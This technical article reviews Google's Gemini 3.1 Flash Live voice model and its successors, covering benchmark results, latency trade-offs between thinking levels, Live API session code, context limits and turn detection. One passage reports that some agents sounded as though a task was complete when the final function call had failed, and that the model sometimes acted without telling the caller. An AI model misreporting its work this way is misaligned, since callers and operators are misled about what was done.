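ServiceNow, a business software company, closed this gap in its own benchmark. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) simulates 213 calls about air travel, human resources in healthcare, and IT support, and grades each call separately on accuracy and experience. To pass on accuracy, the agent must leave the database exactly right, stay faithful to the policy and the facts, and say details such as confirmation codes correctly aloud. To pass on experience, it must keep the conversation moving, give short answers and speak at the right moments.

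None of the 12 systems tested, including 3.1 Flash Live, passed more than half of its calls on both counts. Repeating the same call also gave very different results. For the median system, the share of scenarios it got right at least once was 44 percentage points higher than its score for getting them right every time. A few successful test calls could therefore make a voice agent seem more reliable than it is.

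The April 2026 paper *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* tested function calling with recordings of real, hesitant human speech. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was the fastest model tested and was accurate when it answered, but it did not speak in 22% of the examples. It still made function calls in 86% of those cases. It answered every easy request but was silent on 46.7% of the hard ones.

In the hardware shop example, the model might move the delivery to Friday and then say nothing to the customer, who would probably call back and try to change it again. A cascade in the same test was much slower, taking about ten seconds to complete a task, but it always replied.

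### What people preferred, and what got done

Artificial Analysis launched another kind of test in August 2026, the Speech Agent Arena. Paid participants carry out the same task with two voice agents without knowing which is which, then choose the one they prefer. The tasks include booking a dental check-up and ordering two pizzas within a budget. The votes produce Elo ratings, as in chess. An agent rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. For tasks that need function calls, Artificial Analysis also records how often the agent did what the participant asked.

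Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took the top two places in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), scoring 1,046 points with minimal thinking and 1,014 with high thinking. But it completed only 74.6% and 71.8% of the tasks, respectively. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7%, though people liked it much less, and the standard cascade from ElevenLabs, a speech technology company, completed 90.5%. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, the confidence intervals for Google's model with minimal thinking (69.4% to 79.2%) and the cascade (86.7% to 93.4%) don't overlap, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

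Artificial Analysis adds that some conversations sounded as if the agent had completed the task when the final function call had failed. This kind of failure is especially bad for a business because the caller hangs up believing the request was handled. It also makes the customer statements less informative, because 3.1 Flash Live was best at "natural conversation", which doesn't show whether the task was completed.

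### The standings in December 2026

The table gives Artificial Analysis's scores as of early December for 3.1 Flash Live, its successors and some leading rivals. Full Duplex Bench tests conversational timing by checking whether a model waits through a pause, takes its turn, answers an interruption and keeps talking when the user just says "mm-hmm".

| Model | Big Bench Audio | Full Duplex Bench | τ-Voice 1.0 | Arena rating | Arena tasks completed |
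|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (high) | 99.5% | not listed | 82.8% | 1,051 | 93.0% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 71.6% | 1,062 | 94.8% |
| Gemini 4 Live (high) | 98.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 949 | 90.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% | 984 | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (high) | 97.7% | 91.9% | 68.6% | 927 | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7% | 96.1% | 30.1% | 1,063 | 94.6% |
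| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high) | 96.6% | 74.3% | 37.7% | 1,063 | 73.1% |
| GPT-Realtime 1.5 | 81.4% | 95.7% | 38.8% | 1,000 | 87.9% |

On τ-Voice 1.0, Gemini 4 Live completes twice as many tasks as 3.1 Flash Live did. In June, no model that Artificial Analysis had tested reached 53%. Opinions of voice agents formed in the spring of 2026 are therefore out of date.

Gemini 3.8 Live completes nearly all the Arena's tasks, but it does worse on τ-Voice than the model it replaced. The most likely explanation is that the Arena's tasks are short and the human cooperates, while τ-Voice requires the agent to apply a company's policy and complete several steps that depend on each other. 3.8 Live should be a good choice for booking appointments. Google's Extended Thinking version looks much safer for disputed bills, though people enjoy talking to it less.

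3.1 Flash Live at minimal thinking still has the highest Arena rating on the leaderboard, 1,078, even though Google has since released two successors. The gap in ratings implies that people would prefer it to Gemini 4 Live about two times in three. Gemini 4 Live's rating may well change, because the model only came out on 2 December and Artificial Analysis publishes a rating once a model has made 100 appearances.

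Artificial Analysis combines several of these tests into an overall index. Its June 2026 announcement ranked 3.1 Flash Live fourth. By early December the model was thirteenth, behind all three of its Google successors. Phonic 1.1 was first and Gemini 4 Live was fourth. The index's components have changed since June, so scores from the two dates aren't directly comparable.

Google's more recent launch claims became outdated just as quickly. In *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*, Wheatley (2026) reports that Google announced in September that the Extended Thinking model had set a record of 82.6 on this index and that 3.8 Live ranked first on EVA-Bench. Less than three months later, Extended Thinking ranked eighth on the index, at 79.1. Wheatley gives no EVA-Bench score, so it is unclear whether 3.8 Live passed half of its calls on both accuracy and experience,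 which no system had done in May.

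## Choosing between a fast reply and a reasoned one

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live can start answering about two seconds sooner if it does almost no reasoning first, but it then makes many more mistakes. Google's headline scores come from the slower setting, which uses more reasoning, but the fast setting is the default for developers.

### What happens during the silence

Suppose the hardware shop's customer asks, "Can you move it to Friday?" Four things have to happen before the customer hears a reply:

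1. **The system decides that the customer has finished.** It waits for a stretch of silence, because the customer might only be pausing. Google's Live API capabilities guide puts the server's default wait at about 0.8 seconds and recommends 0.5 to 0.8.
2. **The sound travels.** The program streams the customer's voice as it arrives, so only the last fraction of a second still has to reach Google's server, and then the reply has to come back. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a server 3,000 kilometers away adds at least 0.03 seconds. Real networks are slower, and mobile networks often much slower.
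3. **The model reasons.** This can take almost no time or several seconds, depending on the thinking level.
4. **The model produces its first sound.** Speech arrives in chunks, so the shop's program can start playing the reply before the model has finished generating it.

If the model has to look up the order, the wait for the shop's database comes on top.

People reply much faster. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about 0.2 seconds. The averages ranged from almost zero in Japanese to just under half a second in Danish. People can do this because they plan their answer while the other person is still talking, rather than waiting for 0.8 seconds of silence to be sure it's their turn.

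The same research found that people say yes faster than they say no. A long pause after "Can you move it to Friday?" could therefore lead the user to expect a no, even if the answer is yes.

Google DeepMind promises "immediate, human-like spoken responses" in its model card. The best public timings for the launch version come from Artificial Analysis, which found that the model took 0.96 seconds to respond at minimal thinking and 2.98 seconds at high, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*. Even the faster figure is nearly five times the average human response time.

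The Decoder doesn't specify whether these times include the wait to detect the end of speech. If they do, the model had only 0.16 seconds for everything else at minimal thinking, which seems too short. More likely the wait is extra, and a caller on the default settings would hear about 1.8 seconds of silence at minimal thinking and 3.8 seconds at high. Either way, high thinking adds 2.02 seconds per reply compared with minimal.

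### The thinking level and what it replaced

Developers can set the model's `thinkingLevel` to minimal, low, medium or high. The default is minimal, which Google chose "to optimize for lowest latency".

The previous model, 2.5 Flash Native Audio, had a `thinkingBudget` instead. According to an earlier edition of Google's capabilities guide, this set a number of thinking tokens. A developer could, for example, limit reasoning to 500 tokens. Without a budget, the model used "dynamic thinking", adjusting the amount of reasoning to the question.

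The newer setting is less exact. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes a level as controlling the maximum depth of the model's reasoning, and calls levels "relative guidelines" rather than strict token guarantees. Levels are easier to use, since few developers know how many tokens a task such as rescheduling a delivery takes. But "medium" doesn't correspond to any particular delay, so developers have to time the responses to find out how long callers will wait.

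Because of the change, a developer who replaces the older model's name and removes the old budget switches from dynamic to minimal thinking without choosing to. If the new model then seems worse at reasoning, the thinking level is the first thing to check.

In Google's sample code, the program sets the thinking level in the configuration it sends when it opens a session, so the shop has to pick a level before it knows what the caller wants. The program can also ask for summaries of the model's reasoning, which are useful in testing. If a wrong answer comes with a sensible summary, more thinking probably won't fix it.

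### What two more seconds buy

Google published scores only for the two extremes. The model card doesn't show how low and medium perform, although one of them might well be the best compromise.

| | Minimal (default) | High |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.96 seconds | 2.98 seconds |
| Big Bench Audio (spoken logic puzzles) | 70.5% | 95.9% |
| Audio MultiChallenge (recorded conversations) | 26.8% | 36.1% |
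| ComplexFuncBench Audio (chains of function calls) | not published | 90.8% |

On the puzzles, the model gets about 295 of the 1,000 questions wrong at minimal thinking and 41 at high. The 70.5% score at minimal thinking is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would score close to 40%.

The gain is smaller on Audio MultiChallenge, where the model passes about 163 of the 452 conversations at high thinking, compared with 121 at minimal. Much of that benchmark tests whether the model remembers what the user said and follows earlier instructions, and longer reasoning seems to help with this only to a limited extent. The response times come from Big Bench Audio, so they could differ for these conversations.

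The default setting, minimal thinking, changes how the model compares with others. On Google's own chart for Big Bench Audio, 3.1 Flash Live at this setting comes last of eight entries, more than ten points behind OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 1.5 and twenty behind Google's previous model, which took the test at high thinking. On Audio MultiChallenge, it scores below GPT-Realtime 1.5 but still beats the previous Google model, even though that model used high thinking. The new model is therefore better than its predecessor at following a conversation even with minimal thinking, but it needs more time for puzzles.

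Wu and Ding say in Google's launch post that the 36.1% score was "with 'thinking' on". They also report 90.8% for function calling, but only the chart shows that thinking was set to high. They also promise faster responses in Gemini Live. Each claim may be true, but a developer can't assume that one setting provides both the speed and the scores. The most awkward gap is the missing function-calling score at minimal thinking, because a new voice agent will run on minimal and needs function calls for tasks such as moving a delivery.

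### Three conversations, twenty turns each

The delay from thinking adds up over a conversation. The table is based on the assumption that the 0.8-second wait is extra, and it excludes delays from the phone network and the shop's database.

| | Silence per reply | Over twenty replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two people talking | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 1.76 seconds | 35 seconds |
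| 3.1 Flash Live, high | 3.78 seconds | 76 seconds |

The figure for high thinking is probably an overestimate for ordinary conversation. The level sets a maximum amount of reasoning, and confirming an address needs less than solving a logic puzzle.

**The delivery call** should start at minimal thinking because most of its turns are simple, such as asking for an order number, reading back an address or offering a date. In the Speech Agent Arena, the model completed slightly more tasks at minimal thinking than at high. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no reason to accept 40 more seconds of silence at high. A real call might have only eight turns, with a total of about 14 seconds of silence at minimal and 30 at high.

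If the agent keeps mishandling customers who correct themselves ("Thursday, no, sorry, Friday"), the low thinking level is worth trying. Audio MultiChallenge includes such corrections, and the model did better on that benchmark with more thinking. Google hasn't published scores for low, so the shop would have to replay some recorded calls at both levels and count the mistakes.

A phone customer who hears nothing for almost four seconds may well say "Hello?" The Live API treats speech during a reply as an interruption and discards the unfinished answer. If it also does this while the model is still reasoning, the customer's "Hello?" will cancel the answer they were waiting for.

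A tutoring session is the best case for high thinking. Suppose a student talks through twenty logic problems in a half-hour lesson and asks after each one whether the reasoning is right. Judging by its puzzle scores, the model would get about six wrong at minimal thinking and about one at high. High thinking would raise the student's total wait from 35 seconds to 76, but that's hardly noticeable over half an hour, and people expect a tutor to stop and think. A confident wrong answer could do much more damage than the extra delay.

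**A quick factual question** needs only minimal thinking. If someone asks when the shop closes, the model either has the opening hours in its instructions or has to look them up, and longer reasoning can't supply them. Using high thinking for twenty such questions would add 40 seconds of silence in total, with almost no benefit.

Some short questions still need reasoning, though. To answer "How many 2.4-meter boards do I need for a 7-meter wall?", the model has to divide and round up. A shop that gets many questions like this could give the agent a calculator function and keep the thinking level low.

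Shortening the end-of-speech wait from 0.8 to 0.5 seconds saves six seconds over twenty turns without reducing reasoning, and it stays within Google's recommended range. A wait much shorter than 0.5 seconds risks cutting people off.

### Thinking while talking

The caller hears silence while 3.1 Flash Live reasons. Google designed its later models to reason while something else is happening.

Gemini 3.8 Live has no thinking level, so developers have to leave the setting out. Google's guide describes its reasoning as "interleaved", meaning that the model switches between reasoning and replying. 3.8 Live Extended Thinking reasons in the background, and developers can set its thinking level to low, medium or high. It can acknowledge a question straight away, continue working on it, and give the result when it's ready. *谷歌发布Gemini 3.8 Live与Extended Thinking实时对话模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese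 news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives "let me check" as an example of these acknowledgements and says the model can also tell the user about its progress on a task with several steps.

This makes the developer's program more complicated. With 3.1 Flash Live, a message that the turn is complete means the model has finished answering, but with Extended Thinking the model may have finished only the "let me check". The program has to read a separate status that shows whether work is still in progress or the session is idle. A program that hangs up at the first completed turn could cut the customer off before the real answer.

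Background reasoning seems to help with harder calls. On τ-Voice 1.0, Extended Thinking completed almost twice as many tasks as 3.1 Flash Live at high thinking. Google changed more than the timing of the reasoning between the two models, so the improvement can't be attributed to background reasoning alone. Extended Thinking scored only 35.1% on a banking version of the test, so many calls are still too hard for it.

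With Gemini 4 Live, developers use one model for both quick replies and background reasoning. According to Google's release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, they get the fastest replies if they leave the thinking level unset or set it to minimal. The low, medium and high levels turn on multi-step reasoning.

Google says 4 Live takes 0.39 seconds to produce its first audio, more than three times faster than 3.8 Live, which implies at least 1.17 seconds for 3.8 Live. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 0.96 seconds at minimal thinking. If the measurements are comparable, 3.8 Live, Google's September default, was slightly slower to start speaking than 3.1 Flash Live, which it replaced, and part of 4 Live's improvement in December made up for that. Compared with 3.1 Flash Live, 4 Live is about two and a half times faster.

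The 0.39 seconds can't include the usual wait for the end of speech, because that wait alone is 0.5 to 0.8 seconds at Google's recommended settings. With the 0.8-second default, a caller would hear about 1.2 seconds of silence per turn, or 24 seconds over twenty turns, which is still clearly better than 35 seconds. For most of that silence, the system is waiting to make sure the caller has finished, so an even faster model wouldn't help much.

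Google's December claims, like its March ones, don't show speed and reasoning performance at the same thinking level. McNeal reports the 0.39 seconds and a score of 79.6% on version 2 of τ-Voice, about 14% better than the last model, but doesn't give the thinking level for the score. The release notes link the speed to minimal thinking and the multi-step reasoning to the higher levels. Until Google reports both figures for the same level, users can't count on getting both in the same call.

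### When the first sound is "Let me..."

Artificial Analysis found that 95% of Gemini 4 Live's answers began with an opener such as "Let me...". Such openers are a serious problem for time to first audio as a measure, because it records only when the first sound arrives. A model that says "Let me check that for you" after 0.39 seconds gets the same result as one that says "Yes, Friday's fine" just as quickly.

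The phrase takes well over a second to say. Even if the answer follows immediately, the customer hears the first useful word nearly two seconds after the end-of-speech wait. 3.1 Flash Live at minimal thinking could be faster if it goes straight to the answer.

An opener can be useful while the model is working out an answer or waiting for the shop's database, because it fills time that would otherwise be silent. People use openers for the same reason, and on the phone they show that the line hasn't gone dead. An opener before "We close at six" only makes the answer longer, and hearing one before nearly every answer would get tiresome in a twenty-turn conversation.

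The measure was more informative for 3.1 Flash Live because the model reasoned before it spoke, so the delay included its reasoning time. For models that reason while talking, a developer would do better to time the gap between the customer's last word and the first word that answers the question, such as "Friday" in the delivery call. The shop can get a rough figure from a few dozen recorded test calls run at the thinking level it plans to use.

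## Opening a session and holding a long conversation

A basic phone conversation with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live takes about sixty lines of Python. Two settings that keep a conversation going past the Live API's time limits are off by default, so an agent that works in a five-minute test can fail on a longer call.

### Getting a key

A developer first needs an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to Google. Google issues keys through its AI Studio website, but not every key seems to work with the Live API. In *Gemini 3.1 flash live preview API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user got a 404 ("not found") error when requesting a short-lived token and saw no Live models listed for the key. Turning on billing alone didn't help. The user then created a Google Cloud project, enabled the Gemini API and billing for it, imported it into AI Studio and generated a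 new key there. The new key worked.

The hardware shop's phone agent runs on the shop's own server, where customers can't see the key, so an ordinary key is enough. If a voice assistant on the shop's website connects the customer's browser straight to Google, anyone could extract the key from the page and run up charges. Google's *Ephemeral tokens* describes short-lived tokens for this case. The browser logs in to the shop's server, which requests a token from Google and passes it to the browser to use in place of a key.

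By default, a token can start one session, within one minute, and can send messages for 30 minutes. The shop can also lock it to one model and configuration, so that a visitor can't use it to run a different assistant at the shop's expense. The token's safety still depends on the shop's own login, because tokens protect very little if the server gives them to anyone who asks.

Google's May 2026 instructions required the `v1alpha` version of the API for these tokens, but the current instructions require `v1beta`, so old sample code may fail.

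### From the customer's voice to the reply

The program opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send data at any time. It first sends a configuration with the shop's instructions, the choice of voice, the thinking level and any request for transcripts. According to gemini_ex's *Live API Guide*, the documentation for an independent programming library, the program can't change the configuration while the connection is open, but it can change everything except the model when it resumes a session.

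The Live API uses raw 16-bit PCM audio, which is uncompressed sound stored as a series of two-byte numbers with the lower byte first ("little-endian"). The model's native input rate is 16 kHz, or 16,000 of these numbers per second, and its output rate is always 24 kHz. Traditional phone lines carry sound at 8 kHz. The Live API converts this and other input rates automatically, but the program has to label the rate correctly. If it labels 8 kHz sound as 16 kHz, the customer's speech reaches the model at double speed. The program also has to convert the 24 kHz reply to 8 kHz for the phone line, or the customer will hear a very slow, deep voice.

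The example below handles one call. `phone` stands for the shop's own phone-line code, which converts the sound to and from PCM.

```python
import asyncio
from google.genai import Client, types

client = Client()                        # reads the key from the environment
MODEL = "gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview"

def settings(handle):
    return {
        "response_modalities": ["AUDIO"],
        "system_instruction": "You answer the phone for a hardware shop.",
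        "input_audio_transcription": {},     # transcript of the customer
        "output_audio_transcription": {},    # transcript of the model
        "context_window_compression": {"sliding_window": {}},
        "session_resumption": {"handle": handle},
    }

async def send_customer(session, phone):
    while chunk := await phone.read():       # empty when the customer hangs up
        sound = types.Blob(mime_type="audio/pcm;rate=8000", data=chunk)
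        await session.send_realtime_input(audio=sound)

async def play_reply(session, phone):
    leaving = False
    while True:
        async for event in session.receive():
            if event.go_away:                # this connection will close soon
                leaving = True
            update = event.session_resumption_update
            if update and update.resumable and update.new_handle:
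                phone.handle = update.new_handle
                if leaving:
                    return                   # reconnect with the new handle
            content = event.server_content
            if not content:
                continue
            if content.interrupted:
                phone.stop_playing()         # drop the rest of the old reply
            if content.model_turn:
                for part in content.model_turn.parts:    # read every part
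                    if part.inline_data:
                        phone.play(part.inline_data.data)    # 24 kHz sound
            if content.input_transcription:
                phone.log("customer", content.input_transcription.text)
            if content.output_transcription:
                phone.log("agent", content.output_transcription.text)

async def answer(phone):
    phone.handle = None
    while phone.connected:
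        async with client.aio.live.connect(
                model=MODEL, config=settings(phone.handle)) as session:
            if phone.handle is None:
                await session.send_realtime_input(
                    text="A customer has just called. Greet them.")
            tasks = [asyncio.create_task(send_customer(session, phone)),
                     asyncio.create_task(play_reply(session, phone))]
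            await asyncio.wait(tasks, return_when=asyncio.FIRST_COMPLETED)
            for task in tasks:
                task.cancel()
```

The program sends and receives at the same time, so the customer can talk while the model is talking. The model can output only audio, so the program has to request transcripts if the shop wants a written record. The transcripts arrive in pieces during the call.

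When the customer hangs up, the program leaves the `async with` block, which closes the session. If the connection drops while the customer is still on the line, the program opens a new connection and resumes the conversation.

If the shop wants the agent to end calls itself, the program should play all the remaining sound before it hangs up. The server sends a `generationComplete` message when the model has finished generating its reply, but the customer may still be listening to it.

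This version can discuss a delivery but can't reschedule it, because it has no functions to call. A production version also needs error logging, and a limit on reconnection attempts so that a persistent fault can't keep it trying forever. Pipecat, an open-source framework for voice agents, sets that limit at three consecutive failures in its Gemini Live code.

### Connecting directly or through a partner

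The Live API doesn't provide a phone number, so another service has to answer the call and turn it into an audio stream. Fortin and Schaeff list Voximplant as the partner for incoming and outgoing phone calls. The other partners are LiveKit, Pipecat (by Daily), Fishjam, Vision Agents and Google's Firebase.

Partners also provide WebRTC, the standard that browsers use for live audio and video calls. Remote OpenClaw's *Gemini Live API Development Skill*, a copy of instructions that Google wrote for coding agents, describes the Live API itself as WebSocket-only. A WebSocket delivers everything in order, so if one packet of sound goes missing on a weak mobile connection, everything after it has to wait. WebRTC can skip the missing packet, which usually causes only a small click or gap. With a partner, the customer's phone or browser uses WebRTC to reach the partner's server, which uses a WebSocket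 to reach Google over a much better connection.

Frameworks can also handle some of the session management. For example, VideoSDK's Gemini plugin turns on context compression and session resumption by default.

The disadvantage is that the framework's developers have to keep up with Google's changes. Google reported LiveKit's praise for the model at launch, but LiveKit's June 2026 documentation page, *Gemini Live API plugin*, warns of "known compatibility limitations" with 3.1 Flash Live. Basic conversation and function calling worked, but three LiveKit functions that developers use to make an agent speak, change its instructions or edit its history did not.

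Changing the transport also won't fix a problem in the model. One team on Google's developer forum spent about three weeks exploring WebRTC through LiveKit because its sessions with the previous model, 2.5, kept disconnecting. Moving to 3.1 is what eventually helped.

A partner makes sense for the shop because building a phone gateway is far more work than writing the code above. A company whose phone system already delivers audio to its own server could connect directly and have one fewer supplier to wait for when Google changes something. A browser assistant can also connect directly with short-lived tokens, but should be tested on poor mobile connections first.

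A busy shop also has to check how many sessions it can have open at once, whichever way it connects. *Part 4: Understanding RunConfig*, a chapter in the guide to Google's Agent Development Kit, covers these quotas. An agent that handled every test call perfectly might still turn customers away on the first day of a sale if more people call at once than the quota allows.

### Three changes that can break older code

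Google changed three behaviors between 2.5 Flash Native Audio and 3.1 Flash Live. A program written for the older model may still connect but then fail in ways that are hard to trace.

**One event can carry several parts.** An event is a single message from Google's server. With 3.1, it can contain both a piece of sound and a piece of transcript. A program that reads only the first part, or looks for a transcript only when there is no sound, will lose some content. The customer might miss syllables, or the shop might find gaps in its call records even though the call sounded fine. The example avoids this by checking for each kind of content separately and looping over all the parts.

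**`send_client_content` can only supply the opening history.** This command adds text to the conversation, such as a summary of the customer's last call. According to Google's model page, 3.1 accepts it only at the start of a session, and only if the program turns on `initial_history_in_client_content` in the configuration. To add text later, the program has to use `send_realtime_input`.

If a program uses the old command after the model's first turn, the server returns error 1007. *Generate_reply Times Out on First Dialogue with gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview*, a thread on LiveKit's forum, includes a log with the message "Request contains an invalid argument", followed by a timeout because the reply never starts. LiveKit later made its plugin ignore the affected calls and log a warning. This prevents the error, but the agent still doesn't do what the developer asked.

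This affects phone agents at the start of a call. A developer in *Proactive Greeting fails with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* found that the agent stayed silent until the user spoke, even after several plugin updates. A customer who calls a shop and hears nothing will probably hang up. The example tries to avoid this by prompting the greeting through `send_realtime_input`, but a recorded greeting would be safer. LiveKit's limitation also prevents handoffs, such as a receptionist agent passing the call to a deliveries agent with different instructions. With a direct connection, the shop could try closing it and resuming the session with new instructions.

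Google designed `send_realtime_input` for speed and doesn't guarantee the order in which text and sound reach the model. If the shop's program sends "the Friday van is now full" just as the customer asks for Friday, the model might process the question before the update.

It is unclear whether the restriction still applies. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live not working with LiveKit Agents 1.5.1*, a LiveKit employee quotes David Zhao, the company's chief technology officer, who wrote that Google's Gemini team had confirmed the restriction was temporary. In October 2026, Google's capabilities guide listed the command as working throughout a session with 3.1, but the model page still restricted it to the opening history. The changelog lists "full session client content updates" as a feature of Gemini 3.8 Live, which suggests that 3.1 didn't have this feature in September.

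Google's *Session management with Live API* includes a sample program for 3.1 that uses `send_client_content` for every turn and never turns on the history setting. Under the model page's rule, that program shouldn't work. Until Google resolves the contradiction, `send_realtime_input` is the safer choice for anything after the opening.

By default, a turn in 3.1 includes the detected speech and every video frame the program has sent, even if nobody was talking. In 2.5, a turn included only the periods when the system detected activity. Streaming video constantly therefore uses up the conversation's memory sooner and costs more.

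Suppose a customer of the shop shows a broken hinge on camera for five minutes but talks for only one. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API*, a page for Firebase developers, lists video at 258 tokens per second, so five minutes would use 77,400 tokens, more than half of the context window. Sending frames only while the customer talks would use 15,480. LiveKit's plugin sends one frame per second while the user speaks and one every three seconds otherwise, which would use 36,120.

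The actual figures for 3.1 could be higher because, according to LiveKit, Gemini 3 models use more tokens per frame by default than 2.5 models. Developers can lower token use with the `media_resolution` setting, but this also reduces visual detail. The remaining detail may be enough to identify a hinge but not to read the part number stamped on it.

### How much conversation fits in memory

Google gives a rate of 25 tokens per second for audio, and the model's context window holds 131,072 tokens:

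131,072 ÷ 25 = 5,243 seconds, or about 87 minutes

This is how much sound fits, but the length of the call can differ. The model's replies, the shop's instructions and the results of function calls also take up space. If the system counted the customer's line continuously and the model spoke for half of the call, with both using 25 tokens per second, the window would fill in about 58 minutes. If it leaves out silence, as the default for 3.1 implies, the conversation could last longer. The server reports the number of tokens used during the session, so developers don't have to rely on these estimates.

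With video, the combined rate is 283 tokens per second, and the window fills in less than eight minutes.

### Time limits, compression and resumption

Without extra settings, the Live API ends a conversation long before the window is full.

| Limit | Default | How to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| One connection | About 10 minutes | Session resumption |
| Session with audio only | 15 minutes | Context compression |
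| Session with audio and video | 2 minutes | Context compression |
| Sending with a short-lived token | 30 minutes | A longer expiry time or a new token |

A long phone call reaches the connection limit first. Without resumption, the session ends with the connection at about 10 minutes, before the 15-minute limit. Turning on compression alone would not prevent this.

On the Firebase page, Google attributes the session limits to the size of the context window, but its own token rates don't support this. Fifteen minutes of incoming audio uses 22,500 tokens, about 17% of the window, and two minutes of audio and video uses 33,960, about 26%. Google may well have kept the limits from older models with smaller windows. Remote OpenClaw's copy of Google's instructions gives a window of 32k tokens, a quarter of the size, for Live models without native audio. Two minutes of audio and video would just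 about fill that window, and fifteen minutes of audio would leave some room for replies.

**Context compression** removes the time limit on a session by discarding or summarizing the oldest turns, but it always keeps the system instructions. By default, it starts when the conversation fills 80% of the window and cuts the conversation to half that length. In an audio-only session, this happens after about 70 minutes and leaves roughly the last 35. A long tutoring session could therefore lose the goals a student gave in the first five minutes. The program can save such details and send them again as text.

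Developers can change both thresholds, and copying Google's sample values would be a mistake for most calls. The Firebase example starts compression at 10,000 tokens and keeps 2,000. At 25 tokens per second, the model would drop all but the last 80 seconds of the conversation after less than seven minutes. A customer who gave an order number at the start might have to repeat it.

A smaller window could keep replies from slowing down during a long session. In *Gemini Live Native latency increases over session (real-time translation)*, a developer reports that replies slowed from about 0.3 seconds to between 1.2 and 1.4 seconds within a few minutes, and recovered after a restart. The model may have been slowing down as its history grew, but the developer hadn't confirmed the cause and doesn't name the model version. A shop that sees the same pattern could try starting compression earlier.

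**Session resumption** lets a conversation continue over a new connection. The server periodically sends a handle, a code that identifies the saved state of the session, and the program keeps the latest one. About 60 seconds before the connection limit, the server sends a `GoAway` message. The program then opens a new connection with the handle, and the model still has the conversation so far. In the phone example, the customer's line to the shop stays open, so the switch should cause a short pause at most. Resumption also helps when a customer using the website assistant moves from Wi-Fi to a mobile network.

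A handle stays valid for two hours after the session ends, or 24 hours on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. If the customer's phone battery dies, the shop could resume the conversation when they call back. It should first confirm who is calling, because someone else calling from the same number would otherwise reach an agent that already has the first customer's order and address.

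### The "twice as long" claim

Google Cloud lists a 128K context window for the predecessor, the same size as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's, so a larger documented window doesn't explain Wu and Ding's claim that Gemini Live could follow a conversation "for twice as long".

Google could instead have doubled the app's memory by keeping more of the window after compression. If the old version of Gemini Live kept only a quarter, for example, keeping half would double how far back it remembered. Users would benefit, but the improvement would come from a setting in the app rather than from the new model, so a developer using the Live API wouldn't automatically get it.

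The model may also have become better at using the same window. Its improved score on Audio MultiChallenge somewhat supports this. But that benchmark measures how many short conversations a model passes, not how long it can follow one, so a higher score doesn't show that the model can follow a conversation for "twice as long".

Google didn't specify:

- how long Gemini Live could follow a conversation before or after the change;
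- what counted as following the thread, such as recalling a fact or keeping to an instruction;
- how it tested this, and how often the model succeeded;
- whether the improvement came from the model or from the app.

Google DeepMind's model card doesn't mention the claim, and Fortin and Schaeff didn't repeat it to developers. A simple, fair test would have been to give both versions an order number at the start of a conversation, talk about other things, and ask for the number after 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes. Repeating this with different facts would have shown when each version starts to fail. Users can no longer run this test in the app, which now uses Gemini 4 Live, so the claim will probably remain unverified unless Google publishes its own results.

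## Handling background noise, pauses and interruptions

The Live API uses voice activity detection to decide when a caller has started and stopped speaking. This detects speech but doesn't identify who is talking or to whom, so it can mistake a television presenter for the caller. Google claimed that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was better at telling the two apart, but it published no figures, and the model doesn't include the feature Google had built for this problem.

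### How the Live API decides whose turn it is

Suppose the hardware shop's customer asks, "Can you move it to Friday?"

1. The shop's program streams the sound of the call without a break, including the silences and the television.
2. Google's server detects the start of speech. If the agent is talking at that moment, the server treats the speech as an interruption.
3. The customer stops, and the server starts timing the silence. If the customer carries on before the limit, the turn continues.
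4. When the silence reaches the limit, the server ends the turn and the model replies.

The developer can adjust most of this. The table combines Google's capabilities guide with Google's *Live API*, the technical reference.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `start_of_speech_sensitivity` | High | Low detects speech less often, so it should cause fewer false alarms but may miss a quiet caller |
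| `end_of_speech_sensitivity` | High | Low ends the caller's turn less often |
| `silence_duration_ms` | About 800 | A higher value allows longer pauses but delays every reply |
| `prefix_padding_ms` | Not given | Google defines it in two conflicting ways |
| `activity_handling` | Speech interrupts the reply | `NO_INTERRUPTION` lets the model finish |

The guide and the reference define `prefix_padding_ms` differently. In the guide, it is the amount of earlier sound that the server adds to the start of a turn so that the first syllable isn't lost. In the reference, it is how long speech has to last before it counts as speech. A value of 300 could screen out a short cough, and perhaps a quick "yes" as well, if the reference is right, but it would do nothing about coughs if the guide is right. Playing the same cough with the value set to 20 and then to 300 should show which definition is correct.

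Google's sample configuration sets the silence limit to 100 milliseconds, far below the recommended 500 to 800. In the same guide, Google warns that such a short limit splits sentences at natural pauses.

### When the customer breaks in

When the server discards a reply because the customer has talked over it, it sends an "interrupted" message. The shop's program then has to stop playback and empty its queue of unplayed sound. Otherwise the agent will seem to ignore the customer, even though the model has already stopped generating.

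The model may also be wrong about what the customer heard. Google's server generates speech faster than anyone can listen to it, and after an interruption the session history still includes everything the server has already sent. Suppose the reply is "Friday is free, but there's an extra delivery charge", and the customer says "Great!" after the first three words. If the server had already sent the whole sentence, the history includes the charge, and the model could treat "Great!" as acceptance of a charge the customer never heard. The shop should have the agent ask about any charge separately and wait for an answer.

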